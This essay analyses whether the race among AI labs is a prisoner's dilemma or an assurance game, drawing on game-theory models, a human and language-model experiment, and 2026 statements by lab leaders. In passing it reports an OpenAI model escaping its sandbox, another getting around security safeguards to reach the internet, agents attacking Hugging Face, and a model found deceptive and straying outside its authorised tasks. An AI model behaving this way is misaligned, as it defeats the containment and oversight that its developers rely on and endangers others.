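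The risk may be lower when one lab races alone than when two labs race each other, though. A lab whose rivals are holding back has less reason to skip safety tests than one in a close race. The greed condition depends only on the first risk. If that risk is 5% and the risk in a race between two labs is 10%, the payoffs in the worked example are T = 0.5, R = 0, P = −0.9 and S = −1.4, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Evidence that the current race is dangerous therefore doesn't show that a lab would stop if its rivals did. But a lab that used its lead to work slowly and carefully would hardly count as racing.

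Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a state should do if its rival will race no matter what. Their claim that racing is against everyone's interest depends on a state being able to influence its rival.

### What lab leaders believe about the risk

In May 2023, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, published in August 2026, collects leaders' remarks on the size of the risk but does not date them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, have put it at 10% or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called it "definitely non-zero" and probably non-negligible.

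The essay concludes that, by these leaders' own standards, an agreement with China to hold back should be possible. A 10% risk is enough to take them out of the prisoner's dilemma if they think a disaster is more than nine times as bad as winning is good. But their statements don't show what ratio they would use, and those by Altman and Hassabis show only that they think the risk is above zero.

A leader's estimate of the danger from AI in general also differs from q in the greed condition, the chance that the lab's own system causes a disaster after the lab has raced alone. Most labs could easily believe their own system would be safer than average. Suppose each of two labs puts its own risk at 5% and its rival's at 30%. With the payoffs of the worked example, each expects 0.5 from racing alone, 0 from mutual restraint, −1.45 from mutual racing and −3.4 from holding back alone. By their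 own estimates the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, but an observer who puts each system's risk at 20% would say they are in an assurance game.

The two labs can't both be right about each other. If an outside evaluation convinced each lab that its own risk was really 20%, neither would want to race alone any more. Overconfidence becomes a bigger problem with more than two labs, because a single lab with a very low estimate of its own risk is enough to keep the race going when the others would stop.

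### Whose gain and whose loss

The threshold also depends on how much a player values winning. One commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* pointed out that the winner might get to shape the whole future according to its own values, which could make W as large as |D| or larger. The threshold q* is 50% if the two are equal and 75% if W is three times |D|.

The commenter doubted that people in power reason this way, but suggested a more personal motive. A leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might see it as the difference between dying and living almost indefinitely. The essay's author thought few government officials would consider this, but heads of labs might.

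This motive works mainly by making restraint worse for the leader. If he is sure to die before a pause ends, restraint is nearly as bad for him as a disaster that kills him, and q* approaches 100%. A pause of a few years is much less bad for a healthy person, who will probably live to see it end. The motive is therefore strongest in someone who is old or ill, or who expects a pause to last for decades. It also requires him to value his own life far above the lives of others.

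Companies raise a similar problem even if nobody in them is unusually selfish, because a company can lose no more than it has. Suppose that winning is worth 1 to a company's owners and that a disaster would cost them 1, their whole investment. Their q* is then 50%. Suppose also that a safe AI is worth ten times as much to the public as to the owners, and that a disaster would be a thousand times as bad for the public as for the owners. The public's q* is then 10/(10 + 1,000), or about 1%. At any risk between 1% and 50%, the company would race against rivals that held back, while the public would want it to stop.

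The public also has less reason to care who wins. Grace argued in Time in 2023 that whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter much to most people but may matter a great deal to researchers and investors who want fame or money. For them, W includes the gain from beating a competitor, which adds nothing to the benefits everyone else gets from the technology.

Still, the people who run a lab have more to lose than their shares in it. A disaster that killed everyone would kill them and their families, and leaders who care about other people will count those people's deaths too. This brings their |D| closer to the public's, by an amount that depends on the person. The gap should be smaller for a government that counts the lives of all its citizens, which is one reason to be careful about applying results for states to companies. Making companies pay for the damage they cause would close only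 part of the gap, because a company can't pay more than it owns.

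## When the race runs over many rounds

The one-shot threshold q* applies when each lab decides once, without seeing its rival's choice. But labs see one another's releases and can speed up or slow down in response. A lab that races while its rival holds back may receive T only until the rival notices and responds.

Kavka's repeated game gave people a reason to worry about later rounds. But the payoffs in a repeated game stay the same from round to round, while in a race they depend on what happened in earlier rounds. A lab keeps the capability it has built, so a lead gained this year still counts next year. Each lab also adds to a danger that all of them share, and a disaster would end the race.

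In Gan's model, each lab fixes its research share permanently, so labs can't react to one another. The model represents danger as a hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes, which adds up over time. With his illustrative numbers, another month of delay is worthwhile under a common rule for all labs if it lowers the accumulated hazard by 0.0025. A racing lab would accept that delay only for a reduction of 0.083, about 33 times as much. A voluntary pledge to keep the jointly best pace would not hold, because rivals couldn't respond if a lab sped up again.

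### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two rival firms that care only about profit and can react to each other. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress.

A safety threshold, which stands for things like the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed g, which is between 0 and 1 and which the firms can't affect. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the hazard may grow with the distance. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If the firms pause above the threshold, the danger remains until the threshold catches up.

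Developing at full speed makes a firm's own profit grow at rate α and its rival's profit shrink at rate β, where α is larger than β. Both firms therefore gain if both develop, and each gains more if it develops alone. Development costs nothing, and the firms ignore any harm to other people. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms took that harm into account.

The comparison is between two strategies for this game, racing and pacing. A racing firm develops at full speed whatever happens. A pacing firm's choice depends on where both firms stand. If they are level, both go at full speed while they are below the threshold and at speed g once they reach it. If they are level but slightly above the threshold, both pause until safety catches up. If they are far above it, both race, because they would lose too much by waiting. A firm that has fallen behind races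 to catch up, and the leader works out whether to wait for it.

### Joint pacing against joint racing

Suppose the hazard is a constant λ above the threshold, and the firms start level with each other and exactly on it. Let r be the rate at which they discount future profits. If both pace, there is no danger and profits grow at rate g(α − β). If both race, profits grow at the full α − β but disaster may end them. As multiples of a firm's current yearly profit, these two futures are worth

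R = 1 / (r − g(α − β))

P = 1 / (r + λ − (α − β)).

R is at least as large as P when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

With g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.04, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02. If we measure time in years, joint racing makes profits grow by 4% a year and joint pacing by 2%. The two extra points of growth just offset a hazard of 2% a year. The cutoff rises with the extra growth that joint racing adds. If joint racing made profits grow by 40% a year, the firms would prefer it to joint pacing as long as the hazard was below 20% a year.

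This only compares R with P. A firm that is thinking of breaking the pace also cares about T, which depends on α and β separately. Suppose first that each firm has to choose between full speed and speed g once, for good. A firm that races alone gains α from its own progress and loses gβ to its rival's slower progress, so

T = 1 / (r + λ − α + gβ)

S = 1 / (r + λ − gα + β).

The table uses α = 0.10, β = 0.06, r = 0.10 and g = 0.5. The last column gives Fudenberg and Koh's result for firms that can change speed at any time. It lists which of the two strategies is an equilibrium when both firms follow it.

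| Hazard per year | T | R | P | S | Game if speeds are fixed for good | Equilibria if firms can react |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25.0 | 12.5 | 14.3 | 8.3 | Deadlock | Racing only |
| 3% | 16.7 | 12.5 | 11.1 | 7.1 | Prisoner's dilemma | Racing and pacing |
| 6% | 11.1 | 12.5 | 8.3 | 5.9 | Assurance game | Pacing only |

The changes come at 2%, where R overtakes P, and at (1 − g)α (5% here), where R overtakes T. Fudenberg and Koh derive the same two cutoffs for firms that can react. If the hazard grows with distance above the threshold, they replace it with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give joint racing from the threshold the same value.

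At 1%, no promise to pace forever would hold, because either firm can guarantee itself at least P by racing, and P is worth more than pacing.

At a 3% hazard, the firms would be in a prisoner's dilemma if they had to fix their speeds permanently, but they can sustain pacing if they see each other's moves. Suppose each firm paces until either one speeds up, then races forever. A firm that speeds up can't collect T, because its rival sees this and races too. It ends up with about P, or 11.1, instead of the 12.5 it could have had by pacing. The threat to race forever is credible because, at any hazard up to 5%, racing is the best reply to a rival that always races.

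Here, the greed condition holds for fixed speeds, but a firm cannot profit from it. A lab could therefore prefer racing alone to having everyone hold back, and still keep to a pace that its rivals could observe.

Racing is also an equilibrium at 3%, and one firm can't end it just by slowing down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, where the hazard rises, a firm with a small lead considers slowing until its rival catches up. If the rival will race regardless, slowing is worth 0.3396 per unit of the leader's current profit and racing on is worth 0.3448, so the leader loses only about 1.5% by slowing. If the rival would start pacing after catching up, slowing would be better. The firms are thus in much the same position as the hunters in a stag hunt, even though the payoffs for fixed speeds are those of a prisoner's dilemma.

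At 6%, when speeds can change, a leader on the threshold gains by keeping to the safe pace for a while, even if its rival never slows down. There is no danger until the rival overtakes it, and this safe period is worth more to the leader than the lead it gives up. The situation is therefore better than in an assurance game with fixed speeds, where racing would still be an equilibrium.

A high hazard doesn't guarantee that the firms will pace. If they are level and already above the threshold, they pause only if safety can catch up soon enough. With the numbers in the table, they will wait up to about 2.6 years at a hazard of 3% and about 6.9 years at 6%. If safety would take longer than that to catch up, both race. So two labs that start to worry late may keep racing at a hazard that would have led them to pace if they had started level with safety.

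Faster safety progress favours pacing, because firms give up less growth by keeping to a safe pace. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 2% to 0.8% and from 5% to 2%, so a hazard of 3% would now rule out universal racing. But if the hazard is proportional to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

Firms in this model pace themselves for profit, and what is more profitable isn't always safer. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the hazard is between the two cutoffs and r + λ is below α, both firms can earn more by taking turns developing beyond the threshold than by pacing steadily, at some risk to everyone.

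The model also assumes that both firms know where the threshold is, but labs have no way to measure it. Two labs that disagreed about how much safety work the next system needed could each sincerely believe the other had moved too fast, and each would then start racing to punish the other.

### When rivals can't see inside the lab

In the model so far, a firm sees its rival's progress immediately. But labs test and use models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag, L, between building a capability and deploying it. Until the firm deploys the capability, it is hidden from the rival, earns nothing and endangers nobody, so the model leaves out accidents inside the lab.

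Now a firm that secretly switches to full speed has L years before its rival can notice. By then, it has built a lead of L(1 − g). With g = 0.5 and L = 2, the lead equals one year of progress at full speed. The rival can then start racing too, but it can't undo the lead, and the cheater earns extra profits from it until a disaster occurs.

Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, can survive any lag if it is above the upper one, and survives between them only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers in the table, the longest lag that still allows pacing is about five months at a hazard of 2.1%, 2.2 years at 2.5% and 4.8 years at 3%. Secrecy does the most damage when the hazard is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile, because a small extra profit is then enough to tempt a firm to race. Joint racing is an equilibrium at every lag.

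A firm can therefore gain by committing to reveal progress before deployment. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the company, such as those from METR, which evaluates AI models. This would shorten the lag without requiring the company to release anything.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study how firms observing each other affects the race in a harsher setting, where a firm that stops can never start again. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race always ends by the point where a firm would stop even if it could continue alone while its rival stood still. When one firm stops there, the other sees it and stops too, so neither has a reason to go further.

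If firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody ever stops and disaster is certain. In the main numerical example, disaster comes after one unit of time on average if a firm keeps racing. Endless racing is an equilibrium there only if detecting that a rival has stopped takes more than 15 units on average. Two firms that know each other to be rational can therefore cooperate even when they learn about each other's decisions quite slowly.

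Suspicion makes this much harder. If each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, and otherwise expects it never to stop, better monitoring can make the outcome worse before it makes it better. When detection takes more than about 2.3 units of time, both firms stopping at once is one possible equilibrium. When it takes between 0.6 and 2.3, each firm would rather keep racing until it has seen the other stop, so both wait and the race ends in disaster. Stopping first is worthwhile only when detection takes less than about 0.6 units, because a rational rival will then follow soon enough. If the chance that the rival is rational is below about 5%, no speed of detection helps.

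Telling rivals what a lab can do is also different from telling them how it got there. In Gan's model, if every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, labs slow to the pace that is best for them jointly. They all work from the same frontier, so no lab can get ahead, and each bears the full danger that its own research adds. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and publishing also helps foreign rivals, which Gan's model doesn't include.

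### People in an experimental race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online, paired them up and asked each to act as a company in a technological race of this general kind. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. They could see each other's previous move, earnings and position. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, which gives an average of nine rounds.

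Both players earned something in each round, and the one with the most steps won a further 100 points, worth £2. If they tied, they shared the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything, including the round earnings. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The loser faced no such risk.

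Of 471 people recruited, 340 completed the experiment. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted in advance that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They found no difference. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group. Participants also chose among gambles before the race, a standard measure of risk preference, and those choices did not predict how they played.

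The rate was higher in the 10% group, at 64.0%. Fernández Domingos and Han added this group after seeing that people weren't playing as their model had predicted. It also had a larger share of South Africans (69%) than the 60% group (23%). The differences between the three groups are no longer statistically significant when the analysis controls for nationality and other characteristics.

The clearest pattern is that participants responded to their rivals. The odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were roughly twice as high if their rival had chosen it in the previous round. Participants who chose Unsafe at the start were also more likely to choose it later.

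The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a participant was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so those who were behind took more risks. This result is only just statistically significant, and it isn't significant if the analysis leaves out the participant's first move. After participants had chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimate is instead that those further ahead were more likely to choose it again.

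These patterns all come from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan in advance. A player's position also depends on their own earlier choices, because Unsafe moves put players ahead. The experiment therefore can't isolate the effect of being behind.

### Which game the participants were playing

In a single round, a player got 2.4 for choosing Unsafe while the other chose Safe, 2 if both chose Unsafe, 1 if both chose Safe, and 0.6 for choosing Safe alone. That gives T > P > R > S, which is deadlock.

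The prize and the risk of a setback change this. If both players choose Safe throughout a nine-round race, they tie, and each gets half the prize plus 1 per round:

50 + 9 × 1 = 59.

If both always choose Unsafe, they also tie, but each keeps the winnings only if no setback occurs. With a maximum risk m, the expected payoff is

(1 − m)(50 + 9 × 2) = 68(1 − m).

The two are equal when 1 − m = 59/68, or m is about 0.13. When m is higher, mutual safety is better for both.

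The other two payoffs follow in the same way. A player who is always Unsafe against someone who is always Safe wins the whole prize and has an expected payoff of (1 − m)(100 + 9 × 2.4) = 121.6(1 − m). The safe player gets 9 × 0.6 = 5.4.

| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game over the whole race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Assurance game |
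| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Assurance game |

If players can only choose between always playing Safe and always playing Unsafe, the race is a prisoner's dilemma only when the maximum risk is between about 13% and 51.5%. None of the three groups faced a maximum risk in that range. In the assurance games, Safe is the better choice if a player thinks the other is likely enough to play Safe too. The threshold is about 68% when the maximum risk is 60%, but only 3% when it is 90%. If participants had thought in these terms, the 90% group should have played much more safely.

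But they could also choose Unsafe just once, which is enough to beat someone who always chooses Safe by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, the setback risk from that one choice is only 10%. The player then expects 0.9 × (100 + 2.4 + 8), or about 99, compared with 59 for playing safe throughout. So a player who is unwilling to choose Unsafe every round against a safe rival can still be tempted to choose it once. Fernández Domingos and Han find that always choosing Safe is never an equilibrium once players can use such strategies. With a maximum risk of 90%, the only equilibrium among the four strategies they consider is for both players to start with Safe and then copy each other's last move.

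The experimenters chose all these payoffs. Raising the maximum risk from 10% to 60% turned a deadlock into an assurance game. The experiment can show how people behave when facing a given prize and risk, and it gives some reason to think they match a rival's recklessness. It can't show whether a lab's T is greater than its R, because that depends on what the lab would gain and lose.

The setback also represents a shared catastrophe poorly, because it hurts only the winner. A player can escape it by losing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster ends both firms' profits, so each has a reason besides competition to care about the other's speed.

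### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game against copies of themselves. They compared the first five rounds of 60 plays by each of seven models with the first five rounds of 340 plays by people. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and 54% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano. It was highest for Google's three Gemini models, at 73% to 83%.

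The models differed from people even more in how varied their play was. Pham and colleagues sorted the plays by their sequence of moves and positions and found eleven common patterns. People's plays included all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. GPT-5.4-nano came within two percentage points of the human average but still did not play like people, since about half of its plays fitted none of the eleven patterns.

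The best predictor of the next move also varied. It was the rival's last move for people and Claude Sonnet 5, the gap between the players for GPT-5-nano, and the maximum risk for two of the Gemini models. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Based on the whole-race payoffs in the table, a player choosing between always Safe and always Unsafe should also pick Unsafe at 10% and Safe at 90%. Claude Opus 5's choices changed far more sharply with the maximum risk than people's did.

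A model may make a sensible-looking series of moves without having followed the game. Pham and colleagues tested how well Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that wasn't among the seven, could follow it by asking 685 questions. The model correctly answered 97% of the questions about the rules and all of those about the payoffs of a single round. But it was right only 22% of the time when it had to update the state of the race after a move, and 17% when it had to calculate an expected payoff. These failures may not carry over to larger models.

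The wording of the prompt also had a large effect on the models. Pham and colleagues varied the description of the company's executive from very cautious to very willing to take risks. The most risk-taking description raised the share of Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points over the most cautious one, depending on the model. In people, a measured taste for risk had almost nothing to do with how often they chose Unsafe. Someone who uses language models to simulate rival labs therefore chooses the payoffs and, through the prompt, much of the behaviour too.

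## What the labs' words and conduct show about their preferences

Fernández Domingos and Han knew their participants' payoffs because they had set them. Nobody has a list of payoffs for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so we have to infer from what these labs say and do whether each would rather race while the others hold back than have every lab hold back.

The labs mostly race, but this is weak evidence of their preferences. A lab would race in a prisoner's dilemma, in deadlock, or in an assurance game if it doubted that its rivals would hold back, and it could release the same models on the same dates in all three.

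If a lab sincerely says it would slow down provided everyone else did, it prefers mutual restraint to a race by all (R > P), which rules out deadlock. But R > P holds in both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game. To tell them apart, we would have to know whether the lab would still hold back if it knew its rival was holding back and it could speed up without being punished.

| What a lab does or would do | Ranking this shows | Games it fits |
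|---|---|---|
| Races while its rivals race | P > S | Prisoner's dilemma, assurance game, deadlock |
| Would trade a race by all for restraint by all | R > P | Prisoner's dilemma, assurance game, harmony, chicken |
| Holds back beside restrained rivals, with no penalty for racing | R > T | Assurance game, harmony |
| Holds back while its rivals race | S > P | Harmony, chicken |

Penalties include whatever rivals might do in return. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of firms that can change speed, two firms that meet the greed condition may still pace themselves, because each knows that the other would notice a breach and start racing. So several years of mutual restraint wouldn't prove that R > T if the labs were watching one another or obeying a law with heavy fines.

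### What the calls for a slowdown compare

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic published a post about recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems can design and build their own successors with little human input. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the company as wanting the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, Anthropic asked for a coordinated and verifiable mechanism that the industry would agree on before needing it. *What’s Happening Now* reports that labs from several countries would agree in advance on what would start and end a pause.

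Anthropic also considered pausing alone. It said that one lab could do this immediately, but that doing so "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation it wanted. Here Anthropic is comparing S with P. The request for a joint pause is a comparison of R with P, though only for a future in which AI improves itself too fast. A lab that would rather race today can also want the option of a joint pause, because the lab gives up little until somebody uses it.

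Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July, wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one ever becomes necessary. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet either. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, and by 2 August Willison (2026) put their number at 1,324. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Even a lab that preferred a race to a general slowdown that summer (the game called Deadlock) could have endorsed it without contradicting itself.

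By September, some lab leaders were talking about slowing down soon. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Pachocki as writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". This is one of the few statements that bear on T. A lab racing alone would face the same unsolved problems as one racing against others, so if OpenAI acted on Pachocki's view, it would soon hold back rather than race ahead of a restrained rival. But he was judging what a lab can responsibly do, which may differ from what the company wants to do.

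Two days later, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading labs, according to the Bloomberg report summarised in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). His statement bears on how OpenAI ranks mutual restraint (R) against mutual racing (P). Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the labs might find it difficult to agree.

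On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. He had two reasons: AI was speeding up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. He proposed three steps, which need different amounts of cooperation:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Anthropic committed to this alone.
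- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This needs the whole industry, and also governments, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Only the first step is unconditional, and letting evaluators in doesn't alone slow anything down. Amodei says that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage" or the American lead. So he expects slowing alone to lose Anthropic its competitive position, and that loss is the difference between P and S. He makes the same comparison for countries. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that if American companies slow by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. He doesn't discuss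 what Anthropic would do if everyone else were pacing and it could break away unpunished.

The other leaders answered within nine hours. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right," but the essay he endorsed contains several conditions, so his reply doesn't reveal his own ranking. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed in the right direction but its details needed work. He had already expressed openness to a pause if it applied to everyone, which again compares R with P. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman later backed independent auditors and shared standards, and said that pacing is different from stopping.

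Amodei draws the same distinction, and it affects which game his company is in. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons, that authoritarian states would build AI first, applies only if those states keep going. His other reasons, that AI has great benefits and can be built safely, would still apply if everybody stopped. He evidently prefers universal pacing to both a universal race and a universal stop, but he doesn't rank the race against the stop. If he would choose the race, Anthropic is in deadlock over stopping, even though it prefers universal pacing to a race.

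He adds that if Anthropic came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". This promise does not depend on what rivals do, so it implies that S > P for Anthropic once the danger is great enough. But Anthropic would decide when the danger had reached that point.

On the same day, 30 November, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Altman's accompanying call for limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people. Such limits would stop a lab from going too far alone as well as alongside others. The essay also praises competition for helping to prevent a concentration of power, which is a reason against becoming the only lab at the frontier. Taken at face value, both points lower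 T. But Altman and Brockman also say that competition drives progress and that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, which makes a race look better compared with restraint by all.

### Restraint that didn't wait for rivals

OpenAI has partly slowed down on its own, although Axios had written on 30 July that no single lab could risk doing so. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet. At the end of September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved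 GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

The releases continued anyway. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis. These launches show that holding back one model needn't keep a lab out of the market for long. They don't prove that OpenAI's pauses were empty, since labs finish training a model some time before they release it.

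Anthropic has changed its position on pausing alone. According to the website Live in the Future, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 contained a binding commitment to stop development if its models outpaced safety. The commitment applied whatever other labs did, so Anthropic was promising to accept S. On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy replaced it with non-binding public goals, on the ground that a lab pausing alone only lets less careful competitors take the lead. That reason is the fear condition, and Anthropic probably believes it, since it gave up a demanding promise because of it. The change is not evidence that Anthropic would race against careful competitors who had stopped.

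Nine months later, Anthropic slowed down alone anyway. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to at least January. The delay was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to safety and security, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026).

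These decisions are direct evidence only about S and P, but they can support an inference about T and R. A lab that speeds up improves its chance of being first but adds some danger. If it holds back while others race, it presumably thinks the added danger outweighs the gain. Speeding up while everyone else holds back would normally add at least as much danger, because it would start a race. In the earlier example of two systems that each have a 20% chance of ruining everyone, the first racer adds 20 percentage points of risk and the second adds only 16. So if the gain is about the same in both cases, a lab that holds back when others race should also hold back when they don't, which means R > T.

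The gain may not be the same, though. A lab whose rivals are standing still might win far more customers by speeding up than one that has to compete for them. The inference also holds only if the lab slowed down because of the danger. When OpenAI was considering a slowdown in September, it was so short of computing power that it stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to Siddiqui. A company in that position may lose less by postponing a training run. The Wall Street Journal had reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. Such a model is also a poor product. Better protection for Anthropic's weights makes the public safer, but it also keeps competitors from stealing the company's work.

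Even if danger was the only motive, the conclusion applies only to the amount of restraint the lab has shown. According to 凤凰网's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026), a Chinese news report, Amodei compares the six-week delay with the gap between the leading American labs, which he says is usually only a few months. A lab with a three-month lead would give up nearly half of it in six weeks if it did nothing else in the meantime. But Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

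Anthropic has also quantified how much less it will do alone than under a common rule. Amodei wants a law that would stop companies, for the first 60 to 90 days, from using a much more capable model to improve future models. On its own, Anthropic will wait 14 days, as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds this hopelessly inadequate. He had compared Amodei's September proposal to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 50 km/h instead of 90, when the driver ought to stop. He now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50.

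In September, Amodei hoped that slowing down would provide "an extra year or two". Häggström supposes that self-improvement might take six more generations of Claude to run its course. Over six generations, Anthropic's own 14-day waiting period would add at most 12 weeks, far less than Amodei hoped for. The proposed law's waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months, which could come close.

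We can't infer which game Anthropic is in from the gap between 14 days and 60 or more, because a lab in either game would do less alone than it would accept for everyone. The test is what Anthropic would do if it knew that all its rivals were waiting 75 days and no law or threat obliged it to do the same. If it would wait 75 days too, it is in an assurance game, but if it would start after 14, it meets the greed condition.

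Anthropic's delay comes a little closer to such a test for its rivals. If OpenAI believes that Anthropic won't begin pretraining before January, it can hold back too or try to gain ground. Altman and Brockman's essay proposes shared standards, and Lotz mentions no matching delay. But Google and the Chinese labs are still in the race, so OpenAI could decline to wait because of them, even if it would be willing to wait if everyone did.

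Spending commitments make any slowdown harder to afford. Fortune reported, citing Anthropic's securities filing of 2 November, that the company had about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. In the simple model, such commitments act as a delay penalty, which makes racing more attractive relative to restraint. Anthropic would need much of this computing power just to serve its customers, so the commitments don't prove that it intends to race. But a company that expected a long joint slowdown would probably have committed to less spending.

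### Whether the calls protect the labs that make them

Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic's June call came only days after it reportedly filed to go public at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a similar objection to Amodei's September essay. He agrees that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was then winning the race, had been profitable for two straight quarters and was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. He doubts that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. A slowdown that binds everyone could leave the leader in front, and rules that a rich company can easily meet may keep poorer ones out.

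This is a good reason for the public to examine the terms of a slowdown, but it doesn't show that the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. A lab that likes universal restraint because it preserves the current ranking prefers R to P, just as a lab that fears a catastrophe does. If restraint also protects its income, R rises relative to T, and the lab has less reason to defect.

The criticism assumes that a slowdown preserves the leader's advantage. In the simple model, restraint cancels the race, so a leader that would probably have won gives up more than its weaker rival does. The critics' assumption better describes a leading lab that earns good money from its existing AI systems, while the simple model better describes one that has promised investors a far larger prize.

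Labs that are behind can also gain from a slowdown, if it gives them time to catch up. Self-interest could therefore explain Musk's support as easily as Amodei's. If every lab expects to gain from restraint by all, for whatever reason, then R > P for all of them and they should be able to agree on something, though they may want very different terms.

Other critics doubt that the labs mean what they say. A lab that expects some rival to refuse can promise to slow down if everyone else does, because it doesn't expect to have to keep the promise. A lab that intends to keep racing also usually gains when its rivals hold back (T > P), so it has a reason to recommend restraint whichever game it is in. Anyone in Hobbes's natural condition has a similar reason to promise peace.

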